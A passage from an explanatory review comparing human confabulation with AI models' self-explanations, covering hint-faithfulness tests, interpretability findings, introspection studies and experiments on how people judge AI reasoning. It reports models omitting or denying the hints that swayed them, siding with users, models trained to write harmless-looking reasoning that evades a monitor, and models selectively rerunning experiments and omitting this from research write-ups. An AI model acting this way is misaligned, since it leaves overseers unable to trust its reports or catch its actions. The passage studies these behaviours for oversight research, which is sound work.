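If the model switches to B and then justifies B using only the facts, without mentioning the cue, its explanation is unfaithful. When the cue has no influence, there is none to report, so the clearest results count only the answers that changed. Some of those would have changed without the cue, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.

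Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples before a question so that the right answer always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned position.

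Since then, developers have built "reasoning models", which they train to write at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of these models six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the unfaithful texts in that study tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Detail did not help identify confabulated reasons for choosing a face, and here, treating it as a sign of faithfulness would have misled readers.

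Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an officer who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete account.

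These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Barez and colleagues also mention Zaman and Srivastava's caution that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are.

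### What models answer when somebody asks

A person who leaves out an influence may still admit to it when asked. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) examined whether models do the same, in 9,154 trials with 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models received hints that all pointed to wrong answers. With no special instructions, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their answers.

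That figure looks similar to Anthropic's, but it measures something different.

| Experiment | Models | Hint mentioned | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | 25%, 39% | Answers the hint changed |
| Young | 12 open-weight models | 39.7% to 89.9% | Answers the hint changed |
| Mehta | 11 models | 2.0% to 57.1% | All answers |

Mehta's 20.7% includes many answers in which the model ignored the hint and got the question right. Leaving out a hint that had no effect is not unfaithful, so the figure overstates the problem.

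After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of cases, the model answered that it had noticed the hint. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by going back to it. As Mehta acknowledges, asking about hints may also be enough to prompt a yes.

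Noticing a hint is also different from being swayed by it. In Mehta's full results, models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 answers. Mehta classes 317 of these as denials at the follow-up and only 65 as admissions. The denials can't all be about noticing the hint, because only about 33 follow-up replies denied noticing it. Perhaps the models agreed that they had seen the hint but denied that it had influenced them, though Mehta does not explain the discrepancy. If so, they behaved much like the shoppers who insisted that position had made no difference.

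Mehta also instructed models to check each question for hints and report any they found. The models then reported every hint in the main experiment, and 85% to 90% in a follow-up with more kinds of hint. But they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of 220 answers to questions that contained none. That rate may be too high, because a program searched the answers for words such as "hint" and "notice", and nobody checked its results. The program could have counted "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint.

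Accuracy also fell with the instruction, from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models followed the misleading hints in 53.2% of their answers, up from 29.5%. The word search can't explain these changes, but harder questions may account for some of the difference, because Mehta did not match the questions between conditions. Still, a bank that orders its system to declare every possible influence should check whether the order has changed the recommendations.

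### The schoolbook method

A hint experiment can show that an explanation leaves something out, but to find out what the model did instead, researchers have to examine its internal computations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel processes. One estimated the rough size of the total, the other worked out its last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1.

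The model's explanation of its arithmetic is perhaps the closest AI counterpart to what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain themselves. Anybody could have given the same explanation without knowing what had happened inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

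If that is right, the model learned its explanation of adding from people but not its method. A person who says they carried the 1 is usually telling the truth, because that is how people learn to add. A model can therefore be wrong about how it did an everyday task, even when a person's account of the same task would be reliable. An overseer who has learned that people are fairly reliable about obvious causes could trust a model too much.

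The same line of research found something like motivated reasoning. In a case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The manager who talks up a friend's thin references has real facts to work with, whereas the model made up a number, which a reader with a calculator could have caught.

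These are individual examples from one family of models. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so the researchers may have missed other processes.

### Reports that follow the framing

Suggestion can also change what people report about their own minds. For instance, false feedback made people less accurate about which image they had been concentrating on. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) looked for a similar weakness in models' reports about their own condition.

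Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new objection each time. They also had to rate their strain from 1 to 7 with every action. Some runs included a tool that supposedly reset the model's processing to a calm baseline but only returned a message saying it had. Other runs included a tool that reported whether the system was working.

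After using the reset tool, models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still impossible. The status tool had a smaller effect. In two of the four models, the drop remained even with instructions to ignore such wording and report only on progress.

Some of the drop might have happened without a reset, because the reset tool's description recommended using it when strain was high, and unusually high ratings tend to fall afterwards anyway. That can't easily explain the whole drop, because models with the reset tool also gave lower ratings over the session as a whole.

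The experiment also does not show that the lower ratings were false. Szeider acknowledges that the wording may have changed some internal state that the models then reported accurately, much as a person who takes a sugar pill for nerves may really feel calmer. The ratings were still useless as a guide to how the task was going. They also described a state, whereas a loan officer mainly needs the reasons for a decision.

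### Explanations shaped by training

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues that language models may have a form of confabulation built in, because their training favours probable text whether or not it describes what caused an answer. Training can also push explanations in particular directions.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. Mehta cites research by Sharma and colleagues on how this encourages models to side with the user. In Mehta's follow-up experiment, models adopted a wrong answer 45.5% of the time when the hint was that the user believed it, and mentioned that hint in 43.6% of their answers. They followed an appeal to a textbook almost as often (40.9%) but mentioned it far more often (71.8%). These figures are approximate, with 110 answers for each kind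 of hint, but the difference in how often models mentioned the two hints is large. If an officer reveals a preference before asking for a recommendation, the model may recommend what the officer prefers and give reasons that sound independent of that preference.

Training can also affect the reasoning text. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reward during training depended partly on what a monitor found in that text. Models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still doing what the monitor was meant to catch. Young reports that training in the Anthropic study made models exploit hints more often but did not make them more open about it, and they mentioned the exploited hints less than 2% of the time.

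### Reasons as commitments

Philosophers who study what they call mindshaping raise a different objection to the analogy. They argue that when people give a reason, they take on a commitment as well as describe themselves. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can expect complaints if she hires somebody equally inexperienced the following week, so she has an incentive to make experience count from then on. Even if her reason was wrong about the first decision, it may still become a good guide to later ones.

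Follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiment offer some support. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had given reasons for, even though they had originally rejected it. Strandberg and colleagues also misled people about how they had rated a political policy. Many people's opinions then shifted towards the false rating, and the shift lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

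Many AI explanations can't have this effect. In some systems, one program makes the decision and a separate program explains it. Suppose the explainer attributes a prisoner's high risk score to age when the real factor was ethnicity. The explanation won't make the system use age next time, and the system will keep using ethnicity until somebody finds the mistake.

The objection applies less directly to language models, which write their own explanations. A stated reason stays in the conversation and can influence what the model writes next. But if a bank starts a new conversation for each applicant, the model has no record of the reason it gave for the last refusal. It may still treat the next applicant consistently, but its earlier explanation doesn't commit it to doing so.

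The human side of the argument also has weaknesses. Its supporters point out that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons. That could mean that people are consistent, or that nobody compares one loan file with the other thirty-nine. Commitment also makes a reason more useful for predicting the next decision than for explaining the last one, so it doesn't help an applicant whom the manager has already rejected because of his accent.

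### When the working has to be on the page

Most hints in these experiments are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that reasoning text reveals more when a model cannot do the task without it. METR suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad. Someone doing a long multiplication needs to write out the steps, and those steps show how they did it, even if they would describe their method badly afterwards.

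METR's researchers gave three models hard maths problems and clues to the answers. They chose problems that a model had got wrong in all ten earlier attempts, so a right answer almost certainly meant it had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer. Others had to be deciphered in several steps, such as solving a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and adding 4. In 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not decipher without writing out its reasoning, the researchers found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

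That is a looser standard than the one in the hint experiments. METR illustrates it with an invented example in which a model given the clue "7 + 8 * 2" writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 because of a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. The dream is false, but a reader can still follow the calculation. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complicated clues.

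METR also had a second AI model read the text and judge whether the first had used a clue. The second model identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't, which gives a d′ of about 4.2. The text evidently contained plenty of information about whether a clue was used, though this doesn't show that a human reader would find it. The second model did almost as well with the simplest clues, probably because a model that solves a very hard problem without doing the maths leaves an obvious gap in its working.

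A model can use an applicant's postcode without writing out any reasoning about it, and an explanation that cites missed payments looks complete without mentioning the postcode, so the loan officer has no such gap to look for. METR's results are more encouraging for an overseer who wants to catch a model carrying out a complicated plan.

Reasoning text can also show what a finished report leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, try to invent a better way to train AI. Neither came close to a recent method that human researchers had designed. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely.

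Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method partly on the human one without saying so.

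The models' omissions might be best compared to those of a researcher who tries something twenty times and reports the best result. An overseer who knew about that habit would ask how many runs there had been. Confabulation is a poor description of the omissions, because the transcripts contained the facts missing from the write-ups. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent.

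### Self-reports that proved accurate

Some AI self-reports contain information that an outsider lacks. Morris and colleagues showed this for people by comparing choosers with observers who had seen all their choices. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison between models in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would give an odd or an even number. They trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

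The first model still predicted itself better. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was 17 percentage points more accurate about its own answers than GPT-4o was about Llama's, although GPT-4o was more capable overall. But the models needed training to do this. Before training, they did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, GPT-4o was right about itself only 49.4% of the time, and models struggled to predict anything about longer answers such as stories.

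*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggests that such results could arise without introspection, because two models may differ in training data or design in ways that make each one better at predicting itself. In research that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

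Predicting an odd or even number is also very different from giving the reasons for a decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a closer test, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying cases, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from common sense.

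Singh and colleagues are sceptical of stronger claims. They re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to read their own internal states, and found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did just as well. The classifier had the same role as the outsiders who guessed what had influenced readers of the job applicant's file.

Singh and colleagues also questioned the findings of Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models, which could sometimes detect and name it. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four other models, which often reported an insertion when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards the concept. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to tell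 where it came from.

The most useful result for overseers may come from Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, because it concerns whether a decision would have been different without a particular detail, which is what a loan officer wants to know. They recorded how a model's answers changed when they removed a cue, then trained the model to describe those changes while using a second training signal to keep its behaviour close to the original.

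Training changed the model's behaviour a little anyway, so some of the descriptions it had learned from were out of date. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. If the trained model merely repeated those descriptions, it would predict that removing the hint changes its answer, but if its explanations track its current behaviour, it would predict no change.

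The explanations mostly tracked the model's current behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements that might favour the user, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The effect reversed when Guo and colleagues left out the signal that kept behaviour steady. They also found signs of a shared mechanism, since internal changes that altered the model's answers tended to alter its explanations in the same direction.

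These explanations had a narrow format, and most of the experiments used one fairly small model. The question also included the cue. An officer could learn from a model trained this way what would happen without the postcode, but would have to think of the postcode first. It may then be just as easy to remove the postcode and run the application again.

### How far the likeness goes

Research on human confabulation is of limited help in deciding which AI explanations to doubt, because AI systems don't always explain themselves reliably in the circumstances where people do.

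| Human failing | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulating a reason from shared ideas about how people decide | Describing schoolbook addition after using another method | The shared ideas are about people, so they can be right about a person and wrong about a model doing the same task |
| Overlooking an influence such as position on a table | Leaving a planted hint out of the explanation | Rates vary greatly between models, and researchers can rerun the same question without the hint |
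| Motivated reasoning | Working backwards from a suggested answer, or siding with the user | A person wants a particular conclusion, whereas a model's bias can come from what training rewarded |
| Accepting false information about one's own mind | Reporting less strain after using a tool that does nothing | Nobody has an independent measure of the model's "strain", so the report may not be false |
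| Reporting only the best of many attempts | Leaving reruns out of a research write-up | The reasoning text may record what the write-up omits, unless training has taught the model to hide it |
| Giving a reason that did not drive the decision | Giving a reason that did not drive the output | People tend to act on their stated reasons afterwards, but a model may have no record of them in its next conversation |
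| Knowing only some of the causes of one's choices | Predicting some of one's own answers better than another model can | People show this knowledge without special training, while models in the main experiment needed it and still failed on longer answers |

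## What readers can tell from a model's written reasoning

METR's second AI model could usually detect from reasoning text whether the first had used a planted clue, so the text can contain what an overseer needs, but it is less clear that people can find it. In experiments so far, readers have tried to work out which sentences influenced later ones, whether the answer was right, or whether the argument contained an error. The first of these comes close to the loan officer's task of deciding whether the stated reasons are the real ones, though none matches it exactly.

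### Which sentence influenced which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, define influence by deletion. They remove one earlier sentence from a model's reasoning, keep all the others and have the model write the later sentence again. If the new sentence means something different, the later sentence depended on the one they removed:

c → t if M(q, steps before t) ≉ M(q, steps before t, without c)

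Here q is the question, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means "does not mean the same as". The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' output, so that only the deletion could change it. Another AI model compared the old and new sentences, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

In one of their examples, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. Partway through its reasoning, it writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Readers had to choose which of four earlier sentences this depended on:

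- **A:** an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- **D:** a remark about first understanding the components

The correct answer is C. Without C, the model started to write about what it should find first. B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the distance, but the model wrote much the same thing without B, presumably because the distance was still in the question.

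The researchers gave 50 such questions to 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. The reasoning came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school maths problems. Readers also saw how the later sentence would begin without the crucial one. The better scorers earned a bonus.

Readers averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Everyone had to choose one of four sentences, so being suspicious of the whole text would not have improved a reader's score. The test therefore measures how well readers can pick out the right sentence, regardless of how easily they become suspicious.

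Readers' background made no detectable difference. Those with a science or technology background averaged 28%, and the others averaged 30%. Those who already knew about reasoning text averaged 29%, and those who did not averaged 30%. A master's degree, frequent use of AI and more time per question did not help either, and people who expected to do well did no better than the rest. Levy and colleagues did not measure what readers knew about psychology, so the experiment cannot show whether understanding confabulation would have helped.

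The readers' pooled answers were slightly more accurate than the average reader's. On 25 of the questions, at least half the readers chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct for 10 of the 25 (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions because 11 correct answers would be 44%. The researchers call the consensus a shared illusion, which is fair for the 15 questions on which the most popular sentence was wrong.

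The average also combines very different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's. Readers had some idea of how DeepSeek's sentences were connected, but they would have done better on Qwen's by guessing.

These scores have two limitations. Removing sentence C changed what the model wrote next, but there is no sign that it would have changed the model's answer for how far James ran, and an overseer mostly wants to know about causes that affect the decision. The deletion test can also miss a real cause. If two sentences contain the same figure and the model needs it, removing either one may change nothing because the figure is still in the other.

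Levy and colleagues conclude that models use language under very different rules from people, but to show that, they would have needed to test readers on reasoning written by people as well. Someone solving the sprint problem aloud might also say "let's see" at a point where it affects what they say next, and a listener might be just as bad at noticing. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers other evidence for a difference, citing research in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

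### Right answers and wrong ones

A model's written reasoning might help an overseer decide whether to accept its answer, even if the overseer can't trace how the reasoning worked. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

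The participants were split into five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning text, and the third saw a short summary of it. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

The first three columns of figures in the table come from the paper. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the other figures:

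F = H × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the full reasoning text, that is 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%.

| What readers saw | Precision | Right answers accepted (H) | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of reasoning | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.0% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
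| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full reasoning | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.3% | 0.57 | −0.42 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates, but they put the five groups in the same order of d′.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the model's full reasoning were exactly as accurate as those who read the two-sided explanations. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher. The main difference was that they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. These results do not support the abstract's claim that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell the two apart.

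Readers of the two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, which is the argument for singling those explanations out. Readers of the summary did too, but by a smaller margin. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2, so it also helped readers tell the two apart, though they still accepted many wrong answers.

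These differences may all be noise. Each group made only about 200 judgements, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups' d′ is about 0.5 by a rough calculation. The largest difference in the table is 0.38, so the experiment can't show whether any of the explanations helped people discriminate. The differences in threshold are only slightly clearer.

If the figures are taken at face value, which explanation is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that false trust would show up. If nine answers in ten were right, readers of the full reasoning would judge about 73% of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations about 66%. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could well be true of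 a medical diagnosis, but probably not of a restaurant recommendation.

One of the two-sided explanations was about a calculus problem that DeepSeek had answered correctly. The case for the answer set out a correct solution. The case against it listed mistakes somebody could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but DeepSeek had made none of them. A reader who compares the two sides might well notice that one is a solution and the other a list of hypothetical mistakes, which could help in judging the answer. But the reader can't tell from them how DeepSeek reached the answer, because a different model wrote both sides.

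Readers did not seem to recognize this limitation. When asked after each judgement whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Yet the one-sided arguments came from a model that had seen only the question and the answer. It was in the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, who could give sensible reasons for ratings they had not made.

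People who read the full reasoning text judged answers more accurately when they found the text unhelpful. In those cases they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly, compared with 86.7% accepted and 55.8% judged correctly when they found it helpful. Confusing reasoning may be a sign of a wrong answer. However, people rated the text after deciding, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

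### Flaws in an agreeable argument

Readers could in principle work out the right answer to a school maths problem. With moral judgements, as with many decisions at work, they may already have an opinion. Park and colleagues showed 800 people AI reasoning about moral scenarios. They also varied whether the AI's verdict matched a label based on human annotators' consensus. Readers mostly agreed with the verdicts that matched and disagreed with those that didn't. When the reasoning was sound, their agreement averaged 5.86 out of 7 for matching verdicts and 2.54 for the others.

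Each person saw one scenario and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table shows how many said it did.

| Planted error | Verdict matched the consensus | Verdict went against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Disagreement made people more likely to report errors but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. When the verdict was unpopular, they caught more errors of every kind, but they also reported far more errors in reasoning that had none. If reporting no error counts as accepting the reasoning, their threshold for acceptance became stricter by 0.8 to 1.0, a large shift. Their ability to discriminate, measured by d′, was 1.26 for missing steps when the verdict was popular and 0.56 when it was unpopular. For contradictions, it was 1.88 and 1.53.

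The apparent fall in discrimination is less certain than the shift in threshold. The 4% is only a handful of people, and d′ is very sensitive to small changes in a rate that low. Some of the 27% may also have been reasonable, since someone who thinks a conclusion is wrong has grounds to suspect a mistake in the reasoning behind it, even if they can't identify the mistake.

Spotting a flaw lowered people's trust in the system. Those who noticed a planted error rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 that people gave to sound reasoning. This suggests that readers do take account of the flaws they notice, but they often miss them, especially when they like the argument's conclusion.

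Missing steps were the hardest errors to catch, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common errors in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. A reader can point to a contradiction or check an invented detail against the picture, but nothing on the page marks where a step should be. Some people may also have noticed the gap and thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

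A missing step like this is still easier to find than a hidden cause such as the applicant's postcode, because a careful reader could work out what is missing.

### Confidence in the text and in the reader

Readers who can't judge an argument may rely on its tone instead. Park and colleagues rewrote the reasoning in hedged, neutral and confident language. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These rates appear to include texts with no planted error, because they are too low to cover only the flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore have made readers miss real errors, report fewer imaginary ones, or both.

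A smaller experiment, *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), separated the effects of tone and quality more clearly. In it, 68 people checked factual claims with an AI system's help. Each person saw six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence in it, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the reasoning ended confidently and 84% when it ended doubtfully.

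A sentence unrelated to the quality of the reasoning shifted acceptance by 12 points, while an actual flaw in the reasoning shifted it by 8. Accepting an answer despite flawed reasoning can be reasonable. In one example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its reasoning places Miami in California and then contradicts itself. A reader who knows where Miami is should still accept the answer.

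When asked afterwards how they used the reasoning, many participants described checking its logic step by step. One wrote that they would not trust an answer if any step was wrong. These self-reports only partly match the acceptance rates. Participants did respond to flaws, but they still accepted most of the answers that came with flawed reasoning, and few seem to have mentioned being swayed by a line about the system's confidence. Sun and colleagues did find that some participants valued statements of uncertainty, which would be sensible if answers with those statements were in fact wrong more often.

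Reasoning text can also affect how readers judge their own performance. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law-school entrance test, with an AI assistant that got half of them right. People saw the assistant's answer alone, its answer with a summary of the reasoning, or its full reasoning followed by a button that revealed the answer. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved.

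| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Seeing either kind of reasoning raised trust slightly but did not improve performance. Readers of the full text overestimated their own performance the most because they solved fewer problems than the others, not because their estimates were higher.

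Factors other than the length of the text may have contributed to this result. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries in the other groups, but its full reasoning is not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full texts. They chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the smaller model's reasoning may still have been harder to follow. The button may also have led some people to answer without seeing the model's solution.

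People also rated their confidence on a 100-point scale after each problem. In all three groups, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and this gap did not differ significantly between groups. Reading the reasoning did not help people recognise their own mistakes, which an overseer needs to do to know which cases to recheck.

### What the readers would have needed to know

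None of these experiments taught readers about confabulation, but the results suggest that a general lesson about it and a specific one would help with different problems.

Teaching readers only that explanations can be invented after the fact would most likely make them set a stricter threshold for accepting an answer. That would hardly matter in the exam-problem experiment, because right and wrong answers looked much the same to readers. Even with the best possible threshold for an even mix of right and wrong answers, no group would have gained as much as one percentage point in accuracy. In the sentence-deletion test, readers had no threshold to adjust, so the lesson would have been useful only if it helped them choose between the four sentences.

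The moral scenarios are more promising. When people liked the verdict, they noticed some missing steps but let most pass. If half the arguments had a missing step, these readers would have been about 64% accurate. They could have reached about 74% by being more willing to object, even if they were no better at telling complete arguments from incomplete ones. That estimate depends on the fragile 4% figure, but it suggests that a reminder to be more critical could help people who are too comfortable with a conclusion. A plain instruction might work as well as a lesson in psychology. Making readers more critical could also do harm where nearly all the reasoning is sound.

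More specific advice can improve discrimination, at least for AI checkers. Park and colleagues had AI models look for the planted errors too. With a general instruction, the checkers caught 31% of missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of sound arguments. When the instruction described the kinds of error that might be present, they caught 79% at the same false alarm rate, which raised d′ from about 0.35 to 1.65. When the instruction focused on missing steps, they caught 90% but flagged half of the sound arguments, and d′ fell to about 1.28.

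Nobody has shown that people would respond in the same way, but the pattern resembles the results with jurors, who did better when they learned what to look for and how to use it. It also suggests that a lesson from research on motivated reasoning might carry over, namely that such reasoning can mislead by omission. A reader who remembered this might spend less time checking the stated facts and more time asking what a complete argument would need.

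Readers seem to focus on different parts of a model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that some participants concentrated on the model's initial plan, others on key assumptions, and others on repetition as a sign of trouble. Many found the texts too long to follow, and some searched the web to verify a step. Participants also wanted a tool to flag possible errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that explaining why a model is uncertain may expose inconsistencies and so reduce overreliance, though it also notes that research on explanations and reliance has produced conflicting results.

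Knowing exactly what a system cannot take into account may be most useful. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For the first 20 applicants, the managers and the AI both knew the applicant's education and experience. For the next 20, the managers also had a score for personality fit, the most important of the three factors, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For each applicant, managers made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds.

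When managers saw none of the AI's reasoning, their agreement with it fell from 88.7% to 77.3% once they had the extra score, and their accuracy rose by 18.2 points. When they saw a long version of the reasoning, agreement fell less, from 90.7% to 81.7%, and accuracy rose less, by 15.0 points. A shorter version had nearly the same effect. Managers kept most of the benefit of the extra score, but the reasoning text reduced it somewhat, even though they knew exactly what was missing from the text.

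This experiment can't show how much the warning contributed, because the managers received the missing information at the same time. A loan officer who was told only that a system tends to hide the influence of postcodes would know less than those managers did. The officer might suspect that the system had hidden that influence in a particular case, but couldn't tell whether it had.

This kind of knowledge also has to come from tests of the particular model. Levy and colleagues' readers did nearly twice as well with one model's reasoning as with the other's, and the models in Young's hint experiment also differed widely. An employer that taught staff where one system's explanations go wrong would need to recheck the lesson whenever it changed the system.

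## Whether skill at reading people helps in working with AI

Most readers in those experiments could only read what an AI system had written. Overseers can often ask the system questions too, and some people get much more out of such conversations than others. One possible reason is that they are better at working out what somebody else knows, wants or means, which psychologists call perspective-taking or theory of mind.

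Skill at reading people is different from knowledge about people. A card player may be excellent at guessing an opponent's hand without having studied psychology, and a psychologist who knows the research on confabulation may be bad at it. Better folk psychology is a matter of knowledge, so evidence that socially skilled people work well with AI only indirectly supports the claim that better folk psychology improves oversight. Such evidence would at least show that something people use to understand each other also works on AI systems.

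### Ability alone and ability with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed another team's data from 667 people, who answered multiple-choice questions from a set of 396 in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

People working alone got 55.5% right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. After adjusting for question difficulty, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o raised people's chance of a right answer by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Riedl and Weidmann estimated these gains at 29 and 23 points in the first version of the paper, from 2025.

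An average gain doesn't show who is good at working with AI, because somebody who does well with it might have done just as well without it. To separate the two, the researchers used item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It makes the chance of a right answer depend on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

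The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. This model has two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, where an ordinary exam model has only one. A question's difficulty can also differ between the two conditions.

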